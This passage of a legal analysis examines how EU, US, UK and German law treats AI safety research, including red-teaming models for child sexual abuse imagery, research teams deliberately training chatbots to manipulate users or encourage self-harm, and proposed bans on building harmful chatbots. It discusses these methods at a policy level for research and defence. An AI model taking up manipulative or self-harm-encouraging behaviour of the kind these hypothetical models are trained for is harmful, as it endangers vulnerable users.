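- intentionally use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety;
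- threaten anyone with their findings.

They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The company may not train on their tests without permission.

This is a good model for a safe harbor, and the limit on delay is especially useful. But it protects only evaluators the company has accepted, so a graduate student who tests a chatbot without an invitation can't count on it. Evaluators who get access to a model with few safeguards also don't get a right to retrain it. Meta refused to sign the code, so researchers who study its models can't rely on the code.

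### Case B, from training to release

The team in case B first trains an open-weight model to manipulate people and tests it on simulated users. The Act is unlikely to restrict this stage. Article 2(6) exempts the work if its purpose is purely scientific, and Article 2(8) exempts it in any event. The tests also put no person at risk of manipulation. The team should record its purpose before training starts and keep the model out of any commercial service, because it may need to prove both later.

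A research team might recruit adult volunteers to talk to a deliberately manipulative chatbot. A university team that built the chatbot only for this study can rely on Article 2(6) and the Commission's example about deceptive stimuli. A company team that also wants to improve a product is less secure. It could fall back on Article 2(8) if the trial doesn't count as real-world testing, which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data and check that a system complies with the Act. An hour-long session on a research platform, in which volunteers make invented decisions, is probably a simulation. Putting the chatbot on volunteers' phones for a month looks much more like real-world testing, although the team could reply that it isn't checking whether the chatbot complies with the Act.

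The safest approach is to design the trial so that it would be lawful even without an exclusion. The team could have the chatbot steer volunteers toward a bad choice in a game with small stakes, leave out especially vulnerable people, stop the session if anyone becomes distressed and explain the deception afterwards. This design would distort the volunteers' decisions but would be unlikely to cause significant harm. The European Commission similarly lists security training that sends employees fake phishing messages among the manipulative uses unlikely to cause such harm.

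Consent offers only limited protection. The guidelines distinguish persuasion, where people know about the attempt to influence them, from manipulation, where they don't. A volunteer who agrees to "a study of AI conversation" has not agreed to the hidden technique, and telling them about it in advance could ruin the experiment. The team therefore needs to limit the harm as well as obtain consent. Research-ethics and data-protection rules also apply.

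Testing the chatbot on members of the public who don't know about the study is far riskier. Article 2(6) doesn't expressly require consent, so a team could argue that even this trial is outside the Act. But the preamble calls for all research to follow recognized ethical standards, and a court would have good reason to doubt that Parliament meant to exempt such a trial. The self-harm version should not reach volunteers or the public, since the likely harm counts as significant under the guidelines.

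The research exclusions also don't affect national criminal law. If a participant is injured, prosecutors can charge ordinary offenses such as negligently causing injury. France, for example, punishes provoking another person to suicide if a death or an attempt follows. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's new bans on imagery likewise states that the bans don't rule out criminal prosecution.

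A volunteer, or anyone else with grounds to think the team has broken the Act, could prompt an investigation by filing a complaint. A university that builds its chatbot on another developer's model would normally deal with a national regulator. If a company made both the model and the chatbot, the 2026 amendments generally give the Commission's AI Office exclusive authority, including powers to inspect the company's offices, demand access to the system and impose fines.

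When the study ends, publishing the results and the method shouldn't breach the ban, because a paper is not an AI system. The team can also give the chatbot to another laboratory for replication. That may count as putting it into service, but Article 2(6) expressly allows this if research is the only purpose, and the two laboratories should state that purpose in a written agreement. The team could share the manipulative version on the same terms with other researchers who apply and identify themselves. It has little reason to post the self-harm version publicly, because people who build safety filters can also apply for it, and a stranger who downloads it may be the kind of vulnerable user the team simulated.

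## Testing models for child sexual abuse imagery, 2025 to 2026

The EU accepts red-teaming for CSAM only where national criminal law allows it. This is a major limitation for the direct test in case D, because the test itself can produce an illegal image.

Laws on abuse imagery mostly prohibit the image itself, regardless of who has it or why. Legislators had good reason for this, because a photograph of real abuse harms the child again each time someone views it. But the same rules now apply to a safety team checking a product before its release.

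### Two federal statutes

Section 2252A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly distribute, receive or possess "child pornography," the statutory term for CSAM. The definition covers images made using a real minor, computer-generated images indistinguishable from such images, and images altered to show an identifiable minor. Distribution or receipt carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possession carries up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the images show a child under 12.

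Section 1466A covers obscene images of child sexual abuse, including drawings and cartoons, and it expressly applies even if the child doesn't exist. It also applies to producing such images, which carries the same penalty of 5 to 20 years.

Congress passed section 1466A in 2003 because the Supreme Court had struck down a broader ban the year before, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. That ban covered any sexually explicit image that appeared to show a minor. The Court reasoned that governments may prohibit CSAM because making it harms real children, and that this justification does not apply when no child is involved. It also rejected the argument that such images should be banned because they might encourage abusers. An image that involves no real child is therefore protected speech, unless it is obscene.

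A tester charged under section 2252A has a defense if they can prove that nobody used an actual minor to make the image, but the defense doesn't apply to an image of an identifiable child. The tester can't know in advance whether a model's output will resemble a real person. Even if it doesn't, an explicit image may well be obscene, and section 1466A would then apply.

Under either statute, a person has a defense to a possession charge if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This defense helps a team that accidentally generates one such image while testing something else, but it is nearly useless for a planned test, which would need far more than two outputs to measure anything.

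Both statutes also cover attempts, so a tester could be liable even if the model refuses every request. Neither has an exception for research. A federal prosecutor seems very unlikely to charge a well-known company's safety team over a documented test, but a lawyer asked to approve the test has to consider a five-year minimum sentence.

### United States v. Anderegg

The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026) is the leading appellate decision on these rules and generative AI. Prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, of using an image generator on a personal laptop to make obscene images of children and of sending such material to a minor on Instagram. The government conceded that none of the images in the charges showed a real child.

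The trial judge dismissed the possession charge but kept the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor. On August 25, 2026, the appeals court agreed. Under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), people have a constitutional right to possess obscene material at home. The Supreme Court made an exception for CSAM in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), but that case concerned actual children, and in *Free Speech Coalition* the Court rejected the arguments for extending the exception to invented ones. The appeals judges expressed "some concerns about the lines these cases draw" but said that only the Supreme Court could redraw them.

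The ruling gives safety testers very little protection because it covers possession at home, not in a company's laboratory. Testers also have to produce the images before possessing them, and production remains a crime. The decision binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, where a private person who keeps such images at home now has a constitutional argument that a safety team at the office lacks.

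The team could also argue that the image is not legally obscene because a safety test has scientific value. Material is obscene only if, among other things, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. But the value has to belong to the work "taken as a whole," and a court could easily find that the image has no such value even if the study does.

The constitutional protection may also shrink. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the Supreme Court could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM at scale in 2002 and should reconsider its reasoning. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, also wants the Court to clarify the law. If the justices removed protection from images of invented children, testers would lose one of their few defenses unless Congress wrote an exception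 for them.

### The tests that companies avoid

Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, considers red-teaming one of the most important precautions an AI developer can take. In 2024, Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site Civitai committed to Thorn's safety principles, which include red-teaming for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even though American law makes this testing legally risky.

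*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that Thorn does less red-teaming than it would like because, according to David Rust-Smith, a senior engineer there, there is "so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky." Thorn relies on partners with authority to store and review CSAM, so when one of its models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for those partners to report back before they can fix it.

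Companies can test a model indirectly by examining its lawful output and inferring what else it could make. They can also filter material out of the training data. But Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described preliminary results suggesting that such filtering may not reliably remove an ability. A developer who relies on filtering without a direct test can't be sure it worked.

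Nobody outside the companies knows how much direct testing happens. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but gave no details of its method. Few other companies discuss the subject, perhaps because publicly describing a test could look like admitting to a crime.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor for companies that red-team their models for CSAM. She told Mithani that testers currently work "with one hand tied behind their backs," unlike the people they are trying to stop. She thinks a short bill could pass, and cites the REPORT Act of 2024, a modest law on how long companies must keep their CSAM reports, which the Senate passed by unanimous consent.

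Her other options would be quicker but offer less protection. The Justice Department could state in a public letter that it won't prosecute such tests, much as it did for security research in 2022. The president could also issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either one. A company could also negotiate privately with the department, but hundreds of developers can't all do that.

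Pressure to change the law grew in January 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated very large numbers of sexualized images of women and children. Regulators in Britain, the EU and California opened investigations. Pfefferkorn again argued for a safe harbor that month, in the New York Times.

The Grok scandal is a weaker argument for a safe harbor than it appears. Many of the images were in public posts on X, so xAI didn't need an illegal test to learn what its product was doing. It could also have tested whether Grok would undress a consenting adult in a photo. A safe harbor would most help a company that wants to find such a fault before release but can't do so lawfully.

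Two proposals would partly address the legal risk. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, concerns developers who screen their training data for known CSAM, and would not cover generating images as a test. OpenAI has proposed a safe harbor for states to adopt. It would remove risk under state law but, as Mithani points out about existing state exceptions, would not protect anyone from federal law.

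### Arkansas's exclusion for adversarial testing

Arkansas already has such an exception. Act 977 of 2025 (*House Bill 1877*) extended two of the state's CSAM offenses to AI-generated images that an ordinary person would take for images of a real child. It also excluded images generated in "adversarial testing conducted in good faith" to prevent, detect or reduce the risk of AI systems producing CSAM.

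The exclusion applies only to an "interactive computer service," a term borrowed from the federal law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts. The term roughly means a service or software provider that gives many users access to a server. A company that runs an image generator online probably qualifies, but a university laboratory or a charity such as Thorn probably doesn't when it tests someone else's model. It is unclear whether a developer that only publishes weights qualifies.

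The definition of adversarial testing narrows the protection further. The test must take place in a controlled environment and "in collaboration with an artificial intelligence developer." An outside group that suspects a company's model is unsafe therefore can't test it unless that company or another developer works with them. The definition also refers to evaluation methods set out by NIST, but its wording leaves unclear whether a test has to follow them.

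People who test for "personal or exploitative purposes" lose the exclusion. The exclusion names only a service, but this limit refers to a person, so the legislature presumably meant to protect employees as well. It should have said so, since prosecutors charge employees too. Arkansas also extended a third offense, facilitating child sexual abuse electronically, to computer-generated images, but did not add a testing exclusion to it.

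### Britain's new offense and its authorized testers

Britain has no equivalent of the *Free Speech Coalition* ruling. Making or possessing a realistic indecent image of a child is an offense there, even if the child is invented. A ruling like *Anderegg* would not survive in Britain, as Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain*.

The UK Home Office wrote in the Government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk," if they test whether a model can produce CSAM. "Face significant legal risk" is more accurate, because the Protection of Children Act 1978 has a defense for someone who proves that making an image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could try to rely on this defense, but would have to convince a court that the test was necessary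 when indirect ones were available.

Parliament responded with the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 72 creates a new offense, and sections 111 and 112 let ministers authorize people to test models for child sexual abuse imagery.

Under section 72, it will be a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating CSAM, or to possess, supply or offer such a thing. The term includes programs, electronic information and services, so it clearly covers model weights. The maximum sentence is five years. If a company commits the offense with a director's or manager's consent or connivance, that person is guilty too.

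The section doesn't expressly require intent. Someone who possesses or supplies a generator has a defense if they prove that they didn't know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was. Someone who makes or adapts one has no such defense, probably because the words "for use" already refer to the maker's purpose. Otherwise the developer of any general image model that someone could misuse might be guilty, which Parliament is unlikely to have intended.

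A person also has a defense if they prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Unlike the defense in the 1978 Act, this one doesn't require the act to have been necessary, so it suits a safety team better. But it covers only the generator, so a team that runs the generator and gets an image needs a separate defense for the image.

Section 111 lets ministers make regulations that give authorized testers a defense to the offenses listed in section 112. These include making, possessing and sharing indecent images of children, as well as the new generator offense. The list also covers extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without their consent, neither of which Arkansas's exclusion addresses.

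| | Arkansas Act 977 | UK sections 111 and 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can test | An interactive computer service | Anyone a minister authorizes |
| Approval in advance | None from the state, but the test must involve an AI developer | Required |
| Purpose | Good-faith work to prevent, detect or reduce the risk of AI-generated CSAM | Finding out whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether anyone could use it to do so |
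| Conditions | A controlled environment | Left to regulations and to ministers |
| Legal form | Exclusion | Defense |
| Misuse | Loss of the exclusion | Suspension or withdrawal of the authorization, and possibly a fine |

The British approach leaves almost everything to later decisions. In the memorandum, the UK Government justified this by saying that AI changes quickly, the conditions are likely to be technical and ministers may need to authorize new testers promptly. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but not individual authorizations. Ministers may charge testers fees to recover the cost.

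The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is helping to design the conditions, expects the government to authorize "a small number of organisations" at first, according to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names as candidates AI developers and charities like the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove CSAM from the internet. The conditions are meant to stop images from leaking, limit the tests and protect the well-being of testers, who may have to look at the results.

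None of this protects a tester yet, so British developers still have the legal problem that the Home Office described a year ago. The Act became law on April 29, 2026, and sections 111 and 112 took effect on June 29, but they only let ministers create a defense. Ministers appear to have made no testing regulations by early December 2026. Section 72 was not in force in late August, and no order bringing it into force seems to have appeared since.

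### Liability for other people's images in Germany

A developer that never makes an illegal image can still face charges over images that users make. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) examined when this could happen under German law. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analyzed a set of hypothetical cases, then met to resolve their disagreements.

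They concluded that the user who generates an image is the main offender, but that whoever is responsible for the model could be guilty of aiding the crime. That person can be a researcher who posts the model's weights online. German law doesn't allow criminal charges against companies, so a case would be against an individual.

Aiding a crime requires intent, but foreseeing the crime and accepting the risk can count as intent. The quality of a model's safeguards is therefore important evidence. A developer whose safeguards were state-of-the-art when the user got access is unlikely to be guilty, while one with poor safeguards may appear to have accepted the risk. If the model is downloadable, the user gets access when they download it, not when it was released. A researcher can't update a model in a permanent archive, so safeguards that were adequate at release may be outdated by the time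 someone downloads it.

Some precautions offer developers little protection. Terms of use that forbid CSAM do not shield a developer from liability, and a prosecutor could even cite them as evidence that the developer foresaw the problem. Hosting the model abroad doesn't necessarily help, because German prosecutors can pursue some CSAM offenses committed by foreigners in other countries. If someone else retrains the model, responsibility shifts mainly to the last person who modified it, but Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that the original developer may remain liable.

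These are interpretations, not court decisions, and the team knew of no pending criminal case against an AI provider. However, in 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German business a two-year suspended sentence because customers could reach CSAM through its internet service. A higher court later overturned the conviction.

The study lists red-teaming among the safeguards a developer should use. This gives developers a legal reason to test thoroughly, but the most direct test risks a possession charge. Germany's CSAM statute exempts possession that serves only official or professional duties, or tasks agreed with a state body. A company could argue that checking its product is a professional duty, and a written agreement with the authorities would make its position much stronger.

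German law in this field follows a 2011 EU directive, which requires member states to punish people who produce or possess CSAM "without right." Under the directive's preamble, this phrase allows member states to provide a defense for conduct with a medical, scientific or similar purpose, so a government could probably protect model testing already. The European Commission proposed a revision in February 2024, partly to cover AI-generated material more clearly. An express provision on testing in the revised directive would be more useful than the remark about red-teaming in the AI Act's amendments, because it would address the criminal law that blocks the testing.

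### Abusers who pose as testers

The most serious objection to a safe harbor is that people who want CSAM could claim to be testing for it, and under a vague exception for "research", prosecutors would have to disprove that claim. The *Anderegg* case shows that professional background wouldn't distinguish these people from real testers, because the defendant's résumé described a software engineer with experience of AI models.

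In response, Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. This would exclude someone working alone at home, and an employer can supervise staff and keep records. An employee could still abuse the immunity, so a statute should also require the company to approve each test in advance and log the results. The limit would also exclude independent researchers, including those who want to check a company's claims about its safeguards.

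Britain requires approval before testing begins, which makes it much harder for an impostor to pass as a researcher. Someone found with illegal images and no authorization can't invent a research purpose afterward. But section 111 doesn't protect unapproved researchers, however careful their work. Arkansas's system is easier to use, though a court has to decide after a test whether it was legitimate.

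The British approach is probably right for this subject. Few organizations need to make these images, the images are dangerous if they leak, and an honest tester loses little by applying for permission first. The same approach would be a poor fit for most other safety research, because there are far more legitimate projects and a mistake does less damage.

Pfefferkorn has also encountered the objection in Washington that a safe harbor would help big technology companies when they ought to be punished. Congress could address this with a narrow safe harbor that covers the tester's handling of the images but leaves the company liable for releasing a model it knew to be unsafe.

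### Case D: testing a model and adapting one

The company in case D can begin with tests that don't generate prohibited images. A written request is not a visual depiction, so the team can switch off the image generator and check whether its filters reject prohibited requests. It can also study the model's lawful output, screen the training data, and have an outside organization with legal authority examine anything suspicious.

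If those checks leave real doubt, the company has no safe way to run the direct test in the United States. It could ask the Justice Department for a written assurance, but this would not bind state prosecutors. If the company runs an online service, testing in Arkansas would reduce its exposure only under that state's law. The company should also write down what staff must do if an illegal image appears by accident, since the federal defense depends on prompt action and on nobody else seeing the image.

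A company with staff in Britain can apply for authorization once the regulations exist. It would then need to keep the images in Britain, because sending them to an American colleague for review could count as distribution by the sender and receipt by the colleague.

A company that plans to publish a model's weights may want to know what others could turn the model into. The equivalent of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning would be to retrain the model to produce CSAM. Federal law does not make it a crime to build an image generator as such. The definition of a visual depiction includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image," but a prosecutor would struggle to show that a set of weights is any particular image. The rest of the project is much harder to defend, because using real abuse images as training data would be a serious crime, and running the retrained model to check whether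 the training had worked would be production of CSAM.

In Britain, once section 72 is in force, the team would commit the offense by adapting the model, even before the model generated any images. The team could try to prove that it acted to prevent crime. An authorization might cover the work, because section 111 extends to activities "in connection with" testing whether a technology could create prohibited material. Section 111 fits less well if the team adapts a model only to produce samples for training a detector, because the team would then be testing the detector.

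In Germany, a team that adapted a model and kept it secured would not be aiding anyone, because no user would be committing the main offense. The team could still face liability for any images it made and kept. If the team released the model, it would be the last party to have modified it, and the purpose of the training would be strong evidence of intent.

The law therefore places the tightest limits on testing modified models, where the safety question is most pressing. AISI warns that offenders will keep trying to misuse open-weight models after release, and that checks on the original model can't fully prevent this. By testing only the unmodified model, a company learns fairly little about what a determined person could do with the weights. Until a government authorizes tests of modified models, a company that can't resolve its doubts lawfully should keep the model on its own servers,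 where it can still correct the safeguards.

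## Laws against building harmful chatbots, 2025 to 2026

The laws on abuse imagery mostly punish people for what a model generates. In 2025 and 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Britain also tried to punish people for building a harmful chatbot, which is what the team in case B does.

Earlier chatbot laws regulated the companies that offer the product. New York since November 2025 and California since January 2026 have required operators of companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner, to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. These duties don't apply to a model that nobody uses. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have banned companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm.

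State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). A Tennessee bill seems to have been unusual in criminalizing the training itself, but lawmakers in Texas, Washington and London also wrote bans that covered conduct before release.

| Text | Forbidden act | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
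|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas section 552.052 | Developing or deploying | Intentional aim to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues | In force |
| Tennessee SB 1493, original text | Training | Knowledge | 60 years in prison | Replaced by a study |
| GUARD Act, original text | Designing, developing or making available | Knowledge or recklessness | $100,000 fine per offense | Replaced in committee |
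| GUARD Act, committee text | Making publicly available | Knowledge or recklessness | $250,000 fine per offense | Awaiting a Senate vote |
| House of Lords amendment 422D | Creating, supplying or making available | None stated | 5 years in prison | Rejected |

### The case for punishing the builder

Bereaved parents have been the most influential supporters of these bans. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service offering chatbots with invented personalities. In testimony quoted by K-12 Dive, Garcia blamed chatbots "designed by an AI company to seem human, to gain trust." On this view, the harm came from the company's design choice, so a law that regulates only how people use the product would apply too late to prevent it.

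Garcia also visited the British Parliament in March 2026. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, described the visit when she proposed new chatbot offenses that month. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she argued that when a chatbot entraps a child, the police have no perpetrator to pursue because a chatbot isn't a person. She also cited a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight of ten chatbots would help plan a shooting.

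Intent is also hard to prove, because a company that trains a chatbot to keep users talking may never have wanted anyone to get hurt. A speaker in the same debate, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, said that a bot "does not intend harm, but it can be designed to cause it," and asked ministers to drop any need to prove human intent for AI-generated content.

Families have some reason to distrust the alternatives. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to exempt some of their main products from state safety rules. The article features Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother whose daughter Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Lawsuits can also fail, because a platform's terms may require private arbitration. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made that complaint about the gaming platform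 Roblox in November 2026.

These accounts are a strong case for holding companies responsible for what they release, but a much weaker one for punishing private training, because the children were all talking to products on the market. The best argument for intervening before release is that nobody can recall open weights afterward, but an offense of recklessly releasing a dangerous model would address that without covering models kept on a secure server.

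### Texas and the word "aims"

Only one of these bans, in Texas, is in force. Since January 1, 2026, Section 552.052 of the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) has prohibited anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person" to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime.

The penalties are civil, and only the state attorney general can sue for them. The attorney general must first give written notice and wait 60 days. Someone who fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes their internal policies can't be sued. Otherwise, a court can impose $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the person could have fixed, $80,000 to $200,000 for one they couldn't, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for one that continues. If the attorney general recommends it, a state agency can also suspend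 the license of someone found in violation, which could matter to a psychologist on the team.

The team in case B trains its first chatbot to encourage self-harm, but only simulated users talk to it. The word "aims" decides the case in the team's favor, because the team doesn't aim to encourage any person to do anything. A prosecutor could reply that the model itself aims at self-harm, since the team trained it to. But the statute refers to the manner in which someone develops the system, so the aim that counts should be the developer's.

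The second stage, in which volunteers talk to the manipulative version, is legally safe for a different reason. Steering a volunteer toward a bad choice in a game with small stakes doesn't encourage self-harm, violence or crime. If the team had the chatbot urge volunteers to cheat someone out of money, the team could no longer deny that it aimed to encourage crime.

Texas also gives developers a defense for violations found by testing. A defendant isn't liable if they discover a violation through "adversarial testing or red-team testing," among other methods. This defense fits badly with section 552.052, where a violation requires intent. A company can discover by red-teaming that its chatbot encourages suicide, but it can hardly discover that it intended this. The defense might help a company that finds out what a rogue employee or a supplier has done. It does very little for the team in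 case B, which already knew about the behavior because it put it there.

Two shorter provisions are more useful to researchers. The attorney general can't seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, which covers the whole laboratory stage, but could still ask a court to order the team to stop. A defendant also isn't liable just because another person uses the system in a prohibited way, which would help if the team gave its model to another laboratory and someone there misused it.

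Section 552.057 of the same chapter is less forgiving about intent. It forbids anyone to "intentionally develop or distribute" a system that holds sexual conversations in text while imitating a child. The developer only has to intend to develop the system, so the reason for developing it doesn't matter. A safety team that built such a system to test whether a companion app responds sexually to minors would fall under the ban, and would have to rely on keeping the simulated child undeployed. The neighboring ban on systems for making illegal sexual imagery requires a "sole intent" to produce or distribute that imagery, which a team building a test system doesn't have.

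### Tennessee's felony, which never became law

The statute imagined in the opening section, against anyone who would "knowingly train an AI model to encourage suicide," is very close to a real bill. State senator Becky Duncan Massey introduced SB 1493 in Tennessee in December 2025. As Legilist's *SB 1493* (2026) summarizes it, the original bill made it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to do any of the following:

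- encourage or support suicide or criminal homicide;
- provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversation;
- develop an emotional relationship with someone or act as their companion;
- pose as a licensed health professional;
- behave so much like a human that a user would feel they could become friends;
- encourage someone to withdraw from their family or friends, or to hand over financial or other sensitive information;
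- simulate a human being in appearance, voice or other mannerisms.

A Class A felony in Tennessee, such as second-degree murder, carries 15 to 60 years in prison. The bill would also have let an aggrieved person sue for actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus punitive damages, and let a court order the defendant to retrain the model.

This felony is not Tennessee law, although many web pages still describe it as such. On April 23, 2026, the state Senate replaced the whole bill with an advisory council on AI. The House then replaced that with a study by the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, a state research body, and the Senate agreed the same day. The study became law as Public Chapter 1066 in May, and the commission must report by January 31, 2027. The bill kept its number throughout, which helps explain the confusion. Legilist's entry, for example, puts the status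 "enacted" above a summary that begins with the felony and covers the amendments only at the end.

Under the original bill, the team in case B would have committed the felony as soon as its first training run succeeded. The "knowingly" requirement would not have protected the team, however good its motive. Creating the manipulative version would also have been a felony if the team had trained it to befriend users or get sensitive information out of them.

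The result depends on the word "train". A team that prompted an ordinary chatbot to behave the same way, as Akbulut and colleagues did in their manipulation study, would not have trained anything. The bill would therefore have pushed researchers from training models to prompting them, which can understate how persuasive a model could become.

It would also have criminalized a lot of work that involves no harmful model. Teams that test companion apps use other models to play vulnerable users, and training one of those models to sound convincingly human would have counted as training AI to "simulate a human being." The same would have been true of a company training an AI caller for suicide hotline volunteers to practice with.

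### The GUARD Act before and after committee

Senator Hawley introduced the federal GUARD Act in October 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. The original text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025), created two new crimes for anyone who would "design, develop, or make available" certain chatbots. One covered a chatbot that "poses a risk" of drawing minors into sexual conduct, and the other covered a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. Either crime required only that the person knew this about the chatbot or recklessly disregarded it.

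This bill would have covered the self-harm chatbot in case B. Its definition of a chatbot was broad enough to include a research program run by a handful of people in a laboratory, and it didn't require any users or make an exception for research. Because the team knows what its model does, the words "design" and "develop" would have been enough to cover its work. The penalty was a fine of up to $100,000 per offense, with no prison term, but a criminal conviction would still be very serious for a university.

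The original bill would have affected the volunteer stage too. Anyone who made a chatbot available to people in the United States would have had to verify users' ages and remind them every 30 minutes that the chatbot wasn't human. The bill would also have barred the chatbot from denying that it was a machine if a user asked. A manipulation study in which the chatbot posed as a person would have broken that rule.

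The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a very different text on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a release from the senator's office. Under the replacement, the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), a person commits an offense only by making a chatbot "publicly available." The self-harm offense now requires the chatbot to solicit, induce or coerce minors, and the maximum fine rose to $250,000. The age checks apply only to AI companions, and the disclosure rules only to chatbots offered to end consumers. The replacement also bars the attorney general from regulating AI development beyond the Act's duties and offenses.

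In case B, whether the team commits the offense now depends on the word "publicly." The team can train either version and test it on simulated users without committing the offense. A closed study with adult volunteers very probably isn't an offense either, but the team would be in a weaker position if it let anyone on the internet join. Releasing the self-harm chatbot as an app would be legally dangerous, because the team would know that children could use it and what it would tell them. If the team posted only the weights, it could argue that they are not the "software application" the bill describes, but that argument would fail if the download included a chat program.

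The higher fine and the narrower offense are sensible together. A company that releases a chatbot knowing that it coerces children into self-harm faces a larger penalty than before, and researchers who try to detect such chatbots are not penalized.

The GUARD Act is still a bill. It went on the U.S. Senate's calendar on May 11, 2026, and the Senate appears not to have voted on it by early December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Another Senate committee advanced four competing proposals on addictive design and chatbots in the summer, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes an approaching clash with a package the House had already passed.

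The annual defense bill is the most likely way for any online safety measure to pass before January. However, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026), the child-safety bill in the Senate's amendment to the defense bill is a different one, by Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Richard Durbin. It would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. It applies to running a platform, so it would not affect a contained experiment.

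### The Lords amendment and the word "create"

Kidron's amendment 422D to the British Crime and Policing Bill went furthest in disregarding the builder's state of mind. The amendment made it an offense to "create, supply, or otherwise make available" a chatbot that produces language promoting terrorism or real-world violence, threatens national security, or "encourages activity which threatens public safety." The maximum sentence was five years. Creating a chatbot without first assessing the risk of such content was a separate offense.

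The House of Lords approved a set of these amendments on March 18, 2026. According to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), the set covered a wider range of content when the user was under 18, including material that encourages suicide, self-injury or eating disorders.

The amendments don't expressly require intent, knowledge or recklessness, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supported them, called them "strict offenses." An English court might still have required proof of a guilty mind, because courts presume that serious crimes require one unless Parliament clearly says otherwise. The presumption would matter most for people whose model surprised them, as the insecure-code model surprised Betley and colleagues. If one of that model's malicious answers had promoted violence, the researchers could have been guilty of a strict offense even though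 they hadn't expected the answer.

The team in case B would have had a fairly good chance of avoiding liability. Its self-harm chatbot has no users under 18, so the wider offense probably would not have applied, and a court might well have held that encouraging one adult to self-harm doesn't threaten public safety. But if the training had also made the chatbot promote violence, the team would have committed the offense without releasing it, because the offense included the word "create". Omitting the risk assessment would also have been an offense, but an assessment that found violent content would have been evidence for the main charge.

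Amendment 422D also lacked a defense like the one in section 72 of the same legislation, which protects someone who builds a CSAM generator to prevent or detect crime. This omission is hard to justify, since testing a violent chatbot has much the same protective purpose.

The House of Commons rejected the amendments on April 14, according to Figueiredo's *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (2026). Two days later, Kidron asked the Lords to insist on them and lost by 121 votes to 115, according to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The bill became law without them on April 29. In June, RPC's article still incorrectly described them as pending.

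The government had said it shared Kidron's aim but preferred regulation to new crimes. It took a power to extend the Online Safety Act, which regulates internet services, to AI-generated content, and promised a progress report by the end of December 2026. Lord Hanson, the minister, told the Lords that the disagreement was about what would be most effective and enforceable. Kidron replied, according to Parallel Parliament, that the planned regulations would give parents and children no way to seek redress. The government's approach is much safer for researchers, because the Act regulates services that have users. But the power is broad, and the relevant regulations don't exist yet.

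### Whether a legislature can ban training

In the United States, courts can strike down a ban after it passes. No American court seems to have ruled on a ban on training a model, so legal arguments about one have to draw on cases on similar questions.

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling government interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. A few categories of speech get no protection, including incitement to imminent lawless action and solicitation of a crime.

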